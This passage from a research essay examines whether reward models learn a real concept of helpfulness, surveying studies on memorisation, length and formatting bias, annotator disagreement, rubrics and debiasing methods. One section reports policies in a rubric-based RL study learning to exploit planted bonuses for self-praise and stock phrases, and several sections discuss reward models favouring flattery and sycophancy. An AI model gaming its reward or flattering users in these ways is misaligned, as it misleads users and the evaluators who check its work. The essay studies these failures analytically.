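The PRISM results are hard to reconcile with the core account, which predicts that memorisation does not depend on length. The cluster and mixed accounts both predict that the reward model will often score short preferred answers below the rejected ones in unseen pairs, but the mixed account predicts fewer such errors when the preferred answer is much better. The closest measure of this in the data is how strongly the user preferred the answer, and stronger preferences barely improved the model's accuracy on unseen pairs. This favours the cluster account, or a mixed account with a very small core.

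But one person's rating is a noisy measure of quality, and the analysis had already attributed any quality shared by the better writers' answers to the writers' identity. None of the 84 features measures whether an answer is correct, so the analysis could not have found a core based on correctness. The learned rule is also not entirely superficial, since one of the features that generalised best was doing what the user asked, which is surely part of being helpful.

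These reward models were also small and fairly weak. They had one billion parameters and ranked 63 per cent of unseen pairs correctly in PRISM and 69 per cent in Community Alignment. To study memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. A developer who stopped earlier would probably find fewer memorised pairs. A three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but the recent models that recognised correct maths solutions have up to eight billion parameters and learned from other data. The Shapley values describe only associations, because nobody changed an answer's length or tone to see how its score would change. Language models and other classifiers also assigned most of the feature labels.

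### Is a rule with exceptions a concept?

Psychologists often teach people categories in which most items follow a general rule and a few violate it. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) call this structure "rule-plus-exceptions" in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*. *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning* describes a task in which people sort cartoon flowers into those that prefer sun and those that prefer shade. The flowers vary in their outer petals, inner petals and centres. Each category has a typical member, some flowers that differ from it in one feature, and one exception that differs in only one feature from the typical member of the other category.

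People learn to sort exceptions less accurately than items that follow the rule. But *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports that they are later better at recognising the exceptions as items they have seen before, which suggests that they store them differently. Heffernan and colleagues found that people sorted exceptions more accurately when the exceptions came later in learning, after items that follow the rule.

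Someone who can sort every flower has arguably learned the category. If each feature has two forms, there are only eight possible flowers, so a person can memorise them all. A reward model can't memorise every possible answer to a prompt. The policy keeps writing new answers during training, and the reward model's memory of particular pairs is of little use in scoring them. Verhoeven and colleagues similarly warn that, away from the training data, the models revert to rewarding superficial differences. A rule with memorised exceptions may count as a concept when we describe what the model knows about its training data, but the scores that the policy learns from come from the rule.

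An exception can also be part of a concept in a stronger sense, when the learner knows the reason for it and can apply that reason to new cases. Whales are an exception to the rule that fish-shaped animals in the sea are fish. A child who knows that this is because whales breathe air and suckle their young can classify a dolphin correctly the first time she reads about one. If she has only memorised the case of the whale, she will call the dolphin a fish. Verhoeven and colleagues' comparison tests whether reward models can handle new cases in this way. Before a model was tested on an unseen pair with a short winning answer, it had trained on many other short winning answers, but it had evidently not learned enough from them about when a short answer is better.

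### Would a core have made the exceptions unnecessary?

A reward model that represented how well an answer serves the user would have fewer exceptions to memorise. It could predict, for example, that a one-word reply is right for someone who asked a yes-or-no question. But people also click on the wrong answer or have odd tastes, and no concept of helpfulness predicts those choices. Suppose users chose the shorter answer in 100 pairs, 60 times for a good reason and 40 times by mistake or on a whim. A model that represented helpfulness perfectly would rank the 60 correctly without having seen them and would need to memorise only the 40, while a model that simply preferred longer answers would have to memorise all 100.

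Memorisation alone doesn't show whether a pair is mislabelled or a useful example of a rare case. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) points out that the two can be statistically indistinguishable. A researcher could, however, show the strongly memorised pairs to several new people. If the reward model had a core concept of helpfulness, it should not have needed to memorise the pairs where they confirmed the original choice.

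Rarity partly justifies treating some cases as exceptions. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which introduced the definition of memorisation behind this kind of measurement, argues that datasets often contain too few examples of atypical cases for a model to predict them well. A model may then have to memorise individual labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. That could justify memorising the label for a request that appears only once, but it hardly justifies failing on short answers, which people choose very often.

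Memorising exceptions may even prevent a model from learning the core feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows this with a simple classifier that could use a core feature, a spurious feature that was easier to learn, or details unique to each example. The classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the rest by their unique details. This brought the training loss to zero, so training no longer pushed the classifier towards the core feature. When the examples had no unique details, the same training produced a classifier that generalised well.

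Reward models could go wrong in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the correction from a pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the human choice. This factor is 0.73 when the model scores the chosen answer one point below the other. Once the model has memorised the pair and scores the chosen answer four points higher, the factor is 0.018, about forty times smaller. After that, the pairs that could have taught the model to separate helpfulness from length barely change it. Verhoeven and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it. Researchers could test it by making memorisation harder during training and checking whether the model does better on unseen exceptions.

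### "Thank you. No problem!"

An older experiment shows that a reward model can score an answer higher for containing a typical feature even where that feature doesn't belong. Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a reward model of about seven billion parameters trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the model gave a correct answer a higher score if the text also contained "Thank you. No problem!" Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score, even though there had been no mistake.

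Riggs traced the first effect to four internal features, including one that responded to "No problem!" only after a "Thank you". Suppressing these features lowered the reward, but some wordings still scored higher than the plain answer. Thanks and a gracious reply are typical of conversations that have gone well, and the model rewarded them even where they didn't help.

In the discussion of these results, a commenter counted web addresses in the training data, because the model also gave low scores to text that contained them. "https" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199. The commenter wondered whether the model got those 199 exceptions wrong or whether other features outweighed the rule. Later work used counterfactual memorisation to study this kind of question. According to replies to the commenter, the model had probably never seen an assistant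 use such a phrase in training, and a reward model for ChatGPT would be unlikely to have the same faults.

### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested newer reward models by editing answers, which gives better evidence about causes than associations do. They studied length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting would not bias the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

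The four reward models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset. The table gives their average results. Its last column shows how often they would disagree with the majority if their choices were independent of people's choices but the overall rates stayed the same.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Reward models disagree with the majority | Expected disagreement without any connection |
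|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | not known |

The limit for length follows from the average disagreement over all five features, which was 39.4 per cent.

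A strong preference for a feature is not always a bias, since the reward models chose the more structured answer nine times in ten, but so did people. The models chose the jargon-filled version slightly less than half the time, so they had no general preference for jargon. People rejected it in four pairs out of five, presumably because it made the answer harder to understand, which the models' choices did not reflect. In the formula r = c q + w f, the weight w on jargon may be close to zero, and the error may lie in the model's estimate of how well the answer serves the reader.

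Reward models and people preferred the more sycophantic version about equally often, but they disagreed on two pairs in five, not much less than two unrelated sets of choices would. Similar overall rates therefore don't show that reward models and people judge sycophancy in the same way. Here, sycophancy mostly meant a flattering tone, such as praising the user's question, so these results provide little evidence about agreement with false claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which chose the flattering version in 75 to 85 per cent of pairs.

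The training data can explain some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose the answer structured as a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was, and the answer containing jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one did. These overall rates don't show when a list or a technical term helps, and in the experiment the models could predict little about that beyond the rates themselves.

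The results for vagueness look the worst for reward models but need the most caution. Because the questions required expert knowledge, the researchers judged these pairs themselves, and they knew what they were testing. In the example they print, the vague version is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models may have been responding partly to the layout, which is known to raise their scores.

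The human judgments were not very stable either. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that the three judges were unanimous in 57 per cent of the vagueness pairs that had a clear majority, but in only 22 per cent of the sycophancy pairs and 16 per cent of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree a quarter of the time, although these judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. For length and sycophancy, then, some of the reward models' apparent errors may be disagreements among people about which answer was more helpful.

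## Is helpfulness one thing in human judgments?

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it is unlikely to represent a core of helpfulness unless those choices reflect one. If people call answers helpful for various loosely related reasons, a reward model that adds up features has learned its target correctly, and the cluster account describes people as well as models.

### How developers define it

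Developers have sometimes left "helpful" undefined. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected its preference data, reports that the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had offered two definitions in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The first is a set of notes that reads like a list of typical features: a helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, responds with sensitivity and redirects ill-informed requests, for instance by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. The second, in an appendix, is a single condition: the assistant always tries to do what is in the humans' best interests.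 *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also takes human interests to be what ultimately matters in this framework. The condition explains most of the notes and also when they don't apply. For example, a follow-up question helps if the assistant can't tell what the person needs, but otherwise it wastes her time.

Askell and colleagues reduce helpfulness and harmlessness to one criterion by assuming that being harmed is never in a person's best interest and that failing to do what is in her best interest always harms her. Their reasoning works, but both premises are decisions about how to use the words. The argument shows that someone could define helpfulness as one thing, not that annotators have one thing in mind. The paper also leaves open whether the standard is what people prefer, what they would prefer on reflection, or their wellbeing. This matters for sycophancy because flattering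 a novelist who wants only praise for a weak manuscript helps her by the first standard but probably not by the other two.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists five things a helpful model should attend to: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions, and wellbeing. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work and would like to hear about other bugs, but doesn't want the program rewritten in another language.

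These five things are all facts about the person, not properties of a text. Under the constitution, the helpful response is the one that correctly weighs and addresses her needs. A doctor similarly considers a patient's symptoms, history and wishes to find one thing, the right treatment. But the constitution contains no formula for the weighing, so two people could accept all of it and still disagree about the novelist. The core of helpfulness is vague in such cases, but it can still be a single condition.

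### A relation rather than a feature

Whether an answer serves someone's interests depends on both the answer and the person, just as whether a key fits depends on both the key and the lock. Keys that fit their locks share no distinctive shape, but "fits its lock" is still a definite condition. Similarly, helpful answers could have only a family resemblance as texts and still have in common that they serve the person's interests.

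The constitution mentions that a person who asks for code may or may not want to learn how to write it. Suppose an accountant and a student both ask how to remove duplicates from a list in Python. The accountant has a report due in ten minutes, and the student has an exam tomorrow where she must write such code herself. The table gives invented values, from 0 to 1, for how well two correct answers serve each of them.

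| | One line of working code | Step-by-step lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each answer has the same length, tone and correctness in both rows, so no rule based only on the answers can rank them correctly for both people. The example also shows that "serves the person who asked" is more than a synonym for "helpful", because it identifies a fact outside the text that affects the ranking and lets us predict which way the ranking will move when that fact changes.

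If neither user mentions a purpose, even a perfect reward model must score the answers the same way for both. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who ask this question resemble the accountant, and everyone chooses the answer that serves them better. The model fits these choices best when it scores the single line of code about 0.85 points (ln(0.7/0.3)) higher than the other answer. It will then rank the answers wrongly for every student, even though it represents helpfulness correctly.

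### What people's ratings have in common

Two datasets, *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor *HelpSteer2* (2024), suggest that people judge helpfulness as something fairly unified. Annotators rated answers for helpfulness and four other attributes. The table shows how closely each of the four correlated with helpfulness.

| Attribute | *HelpSteer* | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
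| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the second dataset, correctness alone accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness (a correlation of 0.943, squared), and verbosity for less than half a per cent. Annotators who relied on a cluster of surface features would not produce these figures. But the figures may make helpfulness look more unified than it is, because an annotator who likes an answer may also rate it generously for correctness. The near-zero correlation for verbosity could also come from averaging prompts where length helped with prompts where it hurt.

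Correlations are a poor guide to what annotators mean by helpfulness. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* because stronger language models had written the answers, and most of the answers were coherent. If every answer had been equally coherent, coherence would not have correlated with helpfulness at all, even if annotators considered it essential.

### Preferences that change sign

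The best evidence for a cluster comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), who looked for the reasons behind people's choices in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance which features to count. They converted each answer in seven preference datasets into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other, and they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder described each pair with about four of 32 possible features, and a language model put the features into words. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

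Responding directly to the question and using structured formatting were the only features that consistently helped an answer win. Most of the others mattered in particular datasets, and several helped in one dataset and hurt in another.

| Feature | Where it helps | Where it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | Anthropic data (complying costs 14 points) | Chatbot Arena (refusing costs 31 points) |
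| Informal tone | Reddit (+7 points), Chatbot Arena | PRISM (a neutral, formal tone gains 9 points) |
| Definite statements without qualification | Reddit (+8 points) | PRISM (definite opinions cost 8 points) |
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | Anthropic data |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

A short list of features also predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, achieving 93 per cent of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On the Anthropic data, it achieved only 30 per cent. Movva and colleagues suggest that the remaining improvement may come partly from whether an answer is correct for the particular prompt.

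One of their results is weak evidence against a relational core, and it reflects the method more than how people judge helpfulness. If helpfulness depends on what the user is trying to do, information about the prompt should make choices easier to predict. Yet adding it raised average accuracy only from 0.717 to 0.722, where guessing scores 0.5. One reason may be that answers often repeat what the user asked for, such as a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Their predictor also couldn't represent how well an answer fits a prompt without terms that combined the two. With those terms, the average rose only to 0.726, but accuracy on the Anthropic data rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

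Another explanation for the changes of sign is that people were not judging the same thing in every dataset. Reddit users vote for comments that amuse them, and in about half of the Anthropic comparisons annotators were asked which answer was less harmful. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because correctness might decide those choices. This excluded the part of helpfulness on which the HelpSteer annotators seem to have agreed most. The remaining choices depend mostly on taste, values and manners, and people would probably differ on these whether or not they share a core idea of helpfulness.

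### Several directions in the data

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, argue that a single score can't represent the variety of human preferences. A reward model's last layer computes its score by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a list of weights, so one can think of a preference as a direction in the space of those numbers. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's internal numbers from those of the chosen answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction can serve as its own reward model.

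The researchers tested the first hundred directions on pairs of answers that differed in one attribute. With a small Gemma model, an ordinary reward model trained on the same data picked the right answer in 51 per cent of the pairs about user-friendliness and 69 per cent of those about humour. One direction reached 80 per cent for user-friendliness and 96 per cent for humour. Another was best for storytelling and creative language.

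The useful finding is that one fixed score performed badly when the purpose changed. Finding many directions is not in itself evidence of many kinds of helpfulness, because principal component analysis always returns as many directions as there are numbers in the list. The test also used a different question for each attribute, and even someone with a single concept of helpfulness would agree that an answer that is better as comedy needn't be better as science.

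In a further experiment, the researchers used five example pairs per attribute to set the weight of each direction. Average accuracy with the Gemma model rose from 71 to 90 per cent. But random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85 per cent, so much of the gain came from learning which attribute the test was about. Random directions helped much less with a larger Llama model, however.

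The first direction had the best overall accuracy of the hundred in both models. It could reflect a common core of helpfulness, but it could equally reflect length or some other difference that appears in most pairs. Luo and colleagues did not work out what each direction represents. The preference data also mixed helpfulness with safety, and some of its labels came from a GPT model rather than people.

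### Pooling people with different aims

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study reward models that learn from people who want different things. They call anything that influences people's choices but is not among the reward model's inputs "hidden context", such as the purposes of the accountant and the student. They prove that, with unlimited data on random pairs of answers, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the other answers.

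Suppose half the people who ask for a program want working code and the other half want to learn, and they rank four answers as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants working code | Bare code | Code with comments | Code inside a long essay | Lesson without the finished code |
| Wants to learn | Lesson without the finished code | Code with comments | Code inside a long essay | Bare code |

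The code with comments beats two of its three rivals in both groups, so it scores 0.67. The bare code beats all three rivals in one group and none in the other, so it scores 0.5. The lesson also scores 0.5, and the essay scores 0.33. The learned ranking therefore matches neither group's ranking, and its top answer is not the first choice of either group.

Pooling judgments can do harm, though a compromise may be sensible when nobody knows what the user wants. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20 per cent gain 20, the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But the answer without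 it wins 80 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, however many there are.

Their experiment used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both, then tested how often each model scored an answer that complied with a harmful request above a safe one. The helpfulness model did so in 52.4 per cent of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent, and the combined model in 25.1 per cent. The combined model was somewhat worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which answer people found more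 helpful (68.2 against 72.6 per cent).

These aims are helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show that people hold rival views of helpfulness itself. The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in people's valuations came from the answers rather than from hidden context. Depending on the method, this share was 53 or 41 per cent on the pooled data and 89 or 63 per cent on the helpfulness data alone. Although the crowdworkers had received no definition of helpfulness, their choices in the helpfulness data were much more consistent with a single standard than those in the pooled data. The two methods' estimates differ too much to establish how consistent those choices were.

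Hidden context makes it hard to infer people's concepts from their pooled choices. If every annotator judges answers by how well they serve a purpose, but the data don't record the purposes, the choices will look as if annotators were weighing a list of features. A reward model trained on those choices could then fit the cluster account even though every annotator's concept of helpfulness had a core.

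### Can people share a core and disagree about features?

People who think judgments of helpfulness share a common core can say that annotators favour different features because they have different aims, just as two people who both want clothes suited to the weather will dress differently in Lagos and Oslo. Some of the evidence supports this view.

In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that stressing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. This was puzzling, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. But in the examples, sustainability had nothing to do with what the user wanted. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying second-hand. A list of features can record this as a dislike of sustainability. On the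 relational view, the answer lost because its advice didn't fit the request, and the effect should reverse if the user asks how to live more sustainably. Nobody has tested that prediction on these annotators, and a reward model might well learn a general dislike of sustainability instead.

People also seem to disagree more about a response's form than about whether it should answer the question. The annotators' average weight for continuous prose over lists was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, and about 18 per cent preferred prose. For direct, practical suggestions, the average was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.22. If these weights follow a bell curve, fewer than one annotator in twenty counted such suggestions against an answer.

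*PersonaFeedback* (2025) tested how well answers suited particular users. A reward model scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and none of the five scores correlated much with people's choices. An answer may therefore suit a person better without scoring higher on any general scale. But the reward model may have scored these answers inaccurately.

Different aims can't explain every disagreement so easily. Voters on Chatbot Arena who punish refusals and annotators who reward them may agree about what would help the user but disagree about whether a chatbot should provide it. Askell and colleagues treat such conflicts between people's interests as real, whereas conflicts within one person's interests disappear if all the criteria reduce to one. Invalid moral claims are a harder case because the preference for agreeing with them differs sharply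 between datasets. Here people may disagree about the core of helpfulness, which is whether helping someone means giving her what she wants or what she needs.

The reply also risks explaining too much, because any disagreement between two annotators can be attributed to different aims. The framework of Siththaranjan and colleagues is just as flexible. Its hidden context can include the annotator's identity, in which case a single function of answer and context can fit almost any set of choices. To test the reply, researchers could give several annotators the same description of a user and her purpose, and ask which answer serves her better, regardless of what they would want themselves. The annotators would share a core if most of the disagreement disappeared, and would have different standards if it remained.

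Some disagreement is probably error. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices in the Anthropic data with a reward model's scores and with GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this data, but in only 34 per cent of the pairs it ranked incorrectly both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human labels. We would expect this result if people shared a standard but applied it carelessly, or if both models had learned to favour the same typical features.

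### Do rubrics concede that there is no core?

Some developers no longer rely on one overall judgment of a response. They train reward models to predict several attributes, such as those in HelpSteer, or have a language model grade responses against a rubric (a list of criteria) and use the grade as the reward. This can look like an admission that helpfulness is a cluster of different qualities.

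A fixed list of attributes with fixed weights is the cluster account written as a formula. A rubric written for one prompt is different, because its criteria come from considering what the person asking needs. If someone asks about a sudden pain in the chest, for example, the rubric might require the answer to recommend calling an ambulance and to ask when the pain began. Whoever wrote those criteria was already using the core, so the rubric works like the identification procedures that Osherson and Smith distinguished from a concept's core.

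When a bad answer gets full marks on a rubric, people conclude that the rubric is incomplete and revise it. This supports the view that helpfulness is more than a list of criteria, since otherwise the answer would be helpful by definition. People can also recognize kinds of useless answer they have never met before, which even a longer list in their minds would have had to anticipate.

Anthropic's constitution makes a similar point about rules for chatbots. A rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, for example, will sometimes work against the person's interests. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgment to rules, except where mistakes would have severe consequences, judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would encourage manipulation.

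Rubrics don't prevent reward hacking either. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on instruction-following and medical questions. A larger language model scored its answers against rubrics, and the researchers added a bonus of half a point for a surface feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

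The bonus rewarded a feature of the answer, which was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward rose while the rubric score fell or stalled. The model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

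Policies began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended to start sooner when the feature had been more common in successful answers early in training. In the two combinations without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover it. Surface features typical of good answers thus seem easiest to exploit, even when the reward comes from a rubric.

Because the researchers added the biases on purpose, the experiment can't show how biased ordinary rubric judges are, though Wang and colleagues cite reports of length bias, self-praise and flattering language from recent rubric-based systems. Their measure of true quality was also a rubric score, so the policy exploited something the judge rewarded in addition to the criteria. That could happen whether the criteria define helpfulness or only approximate it, because a judge must decide whether a text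 meets each criterion, and surface features can influence that decision.

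## What is left when a bias is removed from a reward model?

Researchers can make a reward model give less weight to length, formatting or confident wording. If the model represents helpfulness separately from these surface features, it should then score better answers above worse ones, even where the features used to make it rank them wrongly.

### Pairs in which style helps, matches or misleads

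Several of these experiments use RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains how the benchmark varies style. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and each answer has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons, which form three splits.

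| Split | Which answer has more detail or formatting | Effect of favouring style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The better one | Helps the model choose correctly |
| Normal | Neither | None |
| Hard | The worse one | Misleads the model |

The Normal split therefore measures accuracy when the two answers match in style. Suppose a model's estimates of how much better the better answer is follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model then adds 1 point for the richer style. It will be right in 93 per cent of Easy pairs, 69 per cent of Normal pairs and 31 per cent of Hard pairs. Without the extra point, it will be right in 69 per cent of pairs in every split, so Normal accuracy stays the same. If Normal accuracy rises or falls after debiasing, the model has become better or worse at judging content.

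### Correcting the score during or after training

The simplest way to correct length bias is to estimate how scores depend on length and subtract the estimated effect from each score. Fein and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' version of this correction on five reward models, each of which scored 64 answers per prompt. Across all answers to all prompts, the average correlation between score and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In the smallest Skywork model, the same-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, changing a mild preference for longer answers into a stronger preference for shorter ones.

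The likely reason is that the estimate included differences between prompts, which don't matter when all the candidates answer the same one.

ODIN, a 2024 design by Chen and colleagues, separates length from quality during training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes its reward model as having two linear output layers, one for length and one for the quality of the content, with only the second used to train a policy. The quality output doesn't necessarily measure only quality, because it can capture anything besides length that predicts people's choices, including flattery.

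Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose a more general method, which they call a causal reward model. They sort answers into bins by a surface feature, such as length, and measure how far the distribution of scores differs from bin to bin. Training then minimises

preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bins),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version compares all answers at once. It pushes long and short answers towards the same scores even if the long ones are better on average, which is the mistake of aiming for zero correlation. The other version makes the comparison separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones. It allows long answers to score higher overall if people chose them more often, but penalises a link between length and score within each group.

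The researchers also applied the method to sycophancy. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80 per cent of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. Policies trained with the penalty used the phrase much less. But the users in these prompts had always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a phrase's effect on the score, but not whether it would help a reward model favour answers that correct a mistaken user.

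All these methods need someone to name the feature in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the model's internal state into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. The reward depends only on the causal part. They train a second output layer to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training that part to make the prediction fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original state.

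Accuracy on conversations rose from 70.6 to 72.3 per cent on data like the training data, and from 59.7 to 62.3 per cent on other benchmarks. The researchers then planted a stock opening phrase mostly in chosen answers. An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs lost 11.4 points of accuracy when the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, while theirs lost 1.7. The improvement on the ordinary tests is hard to interpret because the answers in those test pairs were not matched for style.

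It is also unclear how this design keeps length out of the causal part. Length helps predict people's choices, so training should remove it from the non-causal part, and the need to reconstruct the original state should then push it into the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may keep length out, but nothing in the training objective identifies which predictors are causes.

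### Removing a direction from the model's activity

Fein and colleagues' method needs no retraining. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates verbose from concise solutions. They then replaced h with

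h − (p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far h points along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then p·h is 3 and the result is (0, 4).

The last layer computes the score as v·h, where v is a list of weights, so the corrected score is

v·h − (p·h)(v·p).

The method lowers an answer's score in proportion to how verbose the model represents it to be. It adds no information, so anything the model ranks correctly afterwards must depend on information that was already in its activity.

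On the maths problems described earlier, removing the direction made most of the recent models better at recognising verbose correct solutions. But the older DeBERTa model's accuracy on these solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, and its accuracy on concise ones was 45.8 per cent. Without length, it had no way to identify a correct solution. On this task, the cluster account therefore fits the DeBERTa model, while the mixed account fits the recent ones.

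The method also worked on hedged wording. After the researchers removed the direction for hedging, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by at most 2 points when the alternative was a direct wrong answer, and two models did slightly better with the hedged answer. The next table shows how often each model preferred the direct version of a correct answer on PlausibleQA, separately for questions the model had ranked correctly and those it had got wrong. The last column gives the difference between the two kinds of question in log-odds.

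| Reward model | Model right: before, after | Model wrong: before, after | Difference in log-odds: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 71.1%, 59.8% | 55.0%, 37.7% | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 97.5%, 65.1% | 82.3%, 27.3% | 2.1, 1.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.0%, 72.0% | 78.9%, 32.4% | 1.6, 1.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 84.6%, 76.5% | 23.5%, 13.4% | 2.9, 3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98.8%, 74.3% | 87.2%, 23.1% | 2.5, 2.3 |

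After the change, every model preferred directness when it had been right and hedging when it had been wrong. Most of them had already been about as sensitive to their own mistakes, since the difference in log-odds between the two cases hardly changed. A large constant preference for directness had hidden this sensitivity. The results were less consistent in maths, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version in 61 per cent of the problems it had got wrong.

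A bias direction can also contain useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for labels of low, medium and high confidence, the correlation between the label Skywork-Llama favoured and its own accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.13. When they subtracted only half of each component, the correlation stayed at 0.35. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The same operation removed mostly bias from Skywork-Qwen-8B but some justified confidence from Skywork-Llama.

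### Why agreement resists

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues found a direction that separated answers that agreed with the user's suggestion from those that disagreed, and removed that direction in the same way. The table shows the results on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks. In bad agreement, the model switches from a right answer to the user's wrong one, and in good agreement, it switches from a wrong answer to the user's right one.

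| Reward model | Bad agreement: before, after | Good agreement: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 68.7%, 64.6% | 41.2%, 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5%, 30.2% | 65.9%, 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5%, 16.0% | 57.0%, 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4%, 52.4% | 78.0%, 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5%, 17.7% | 35.9%, 16.0% |

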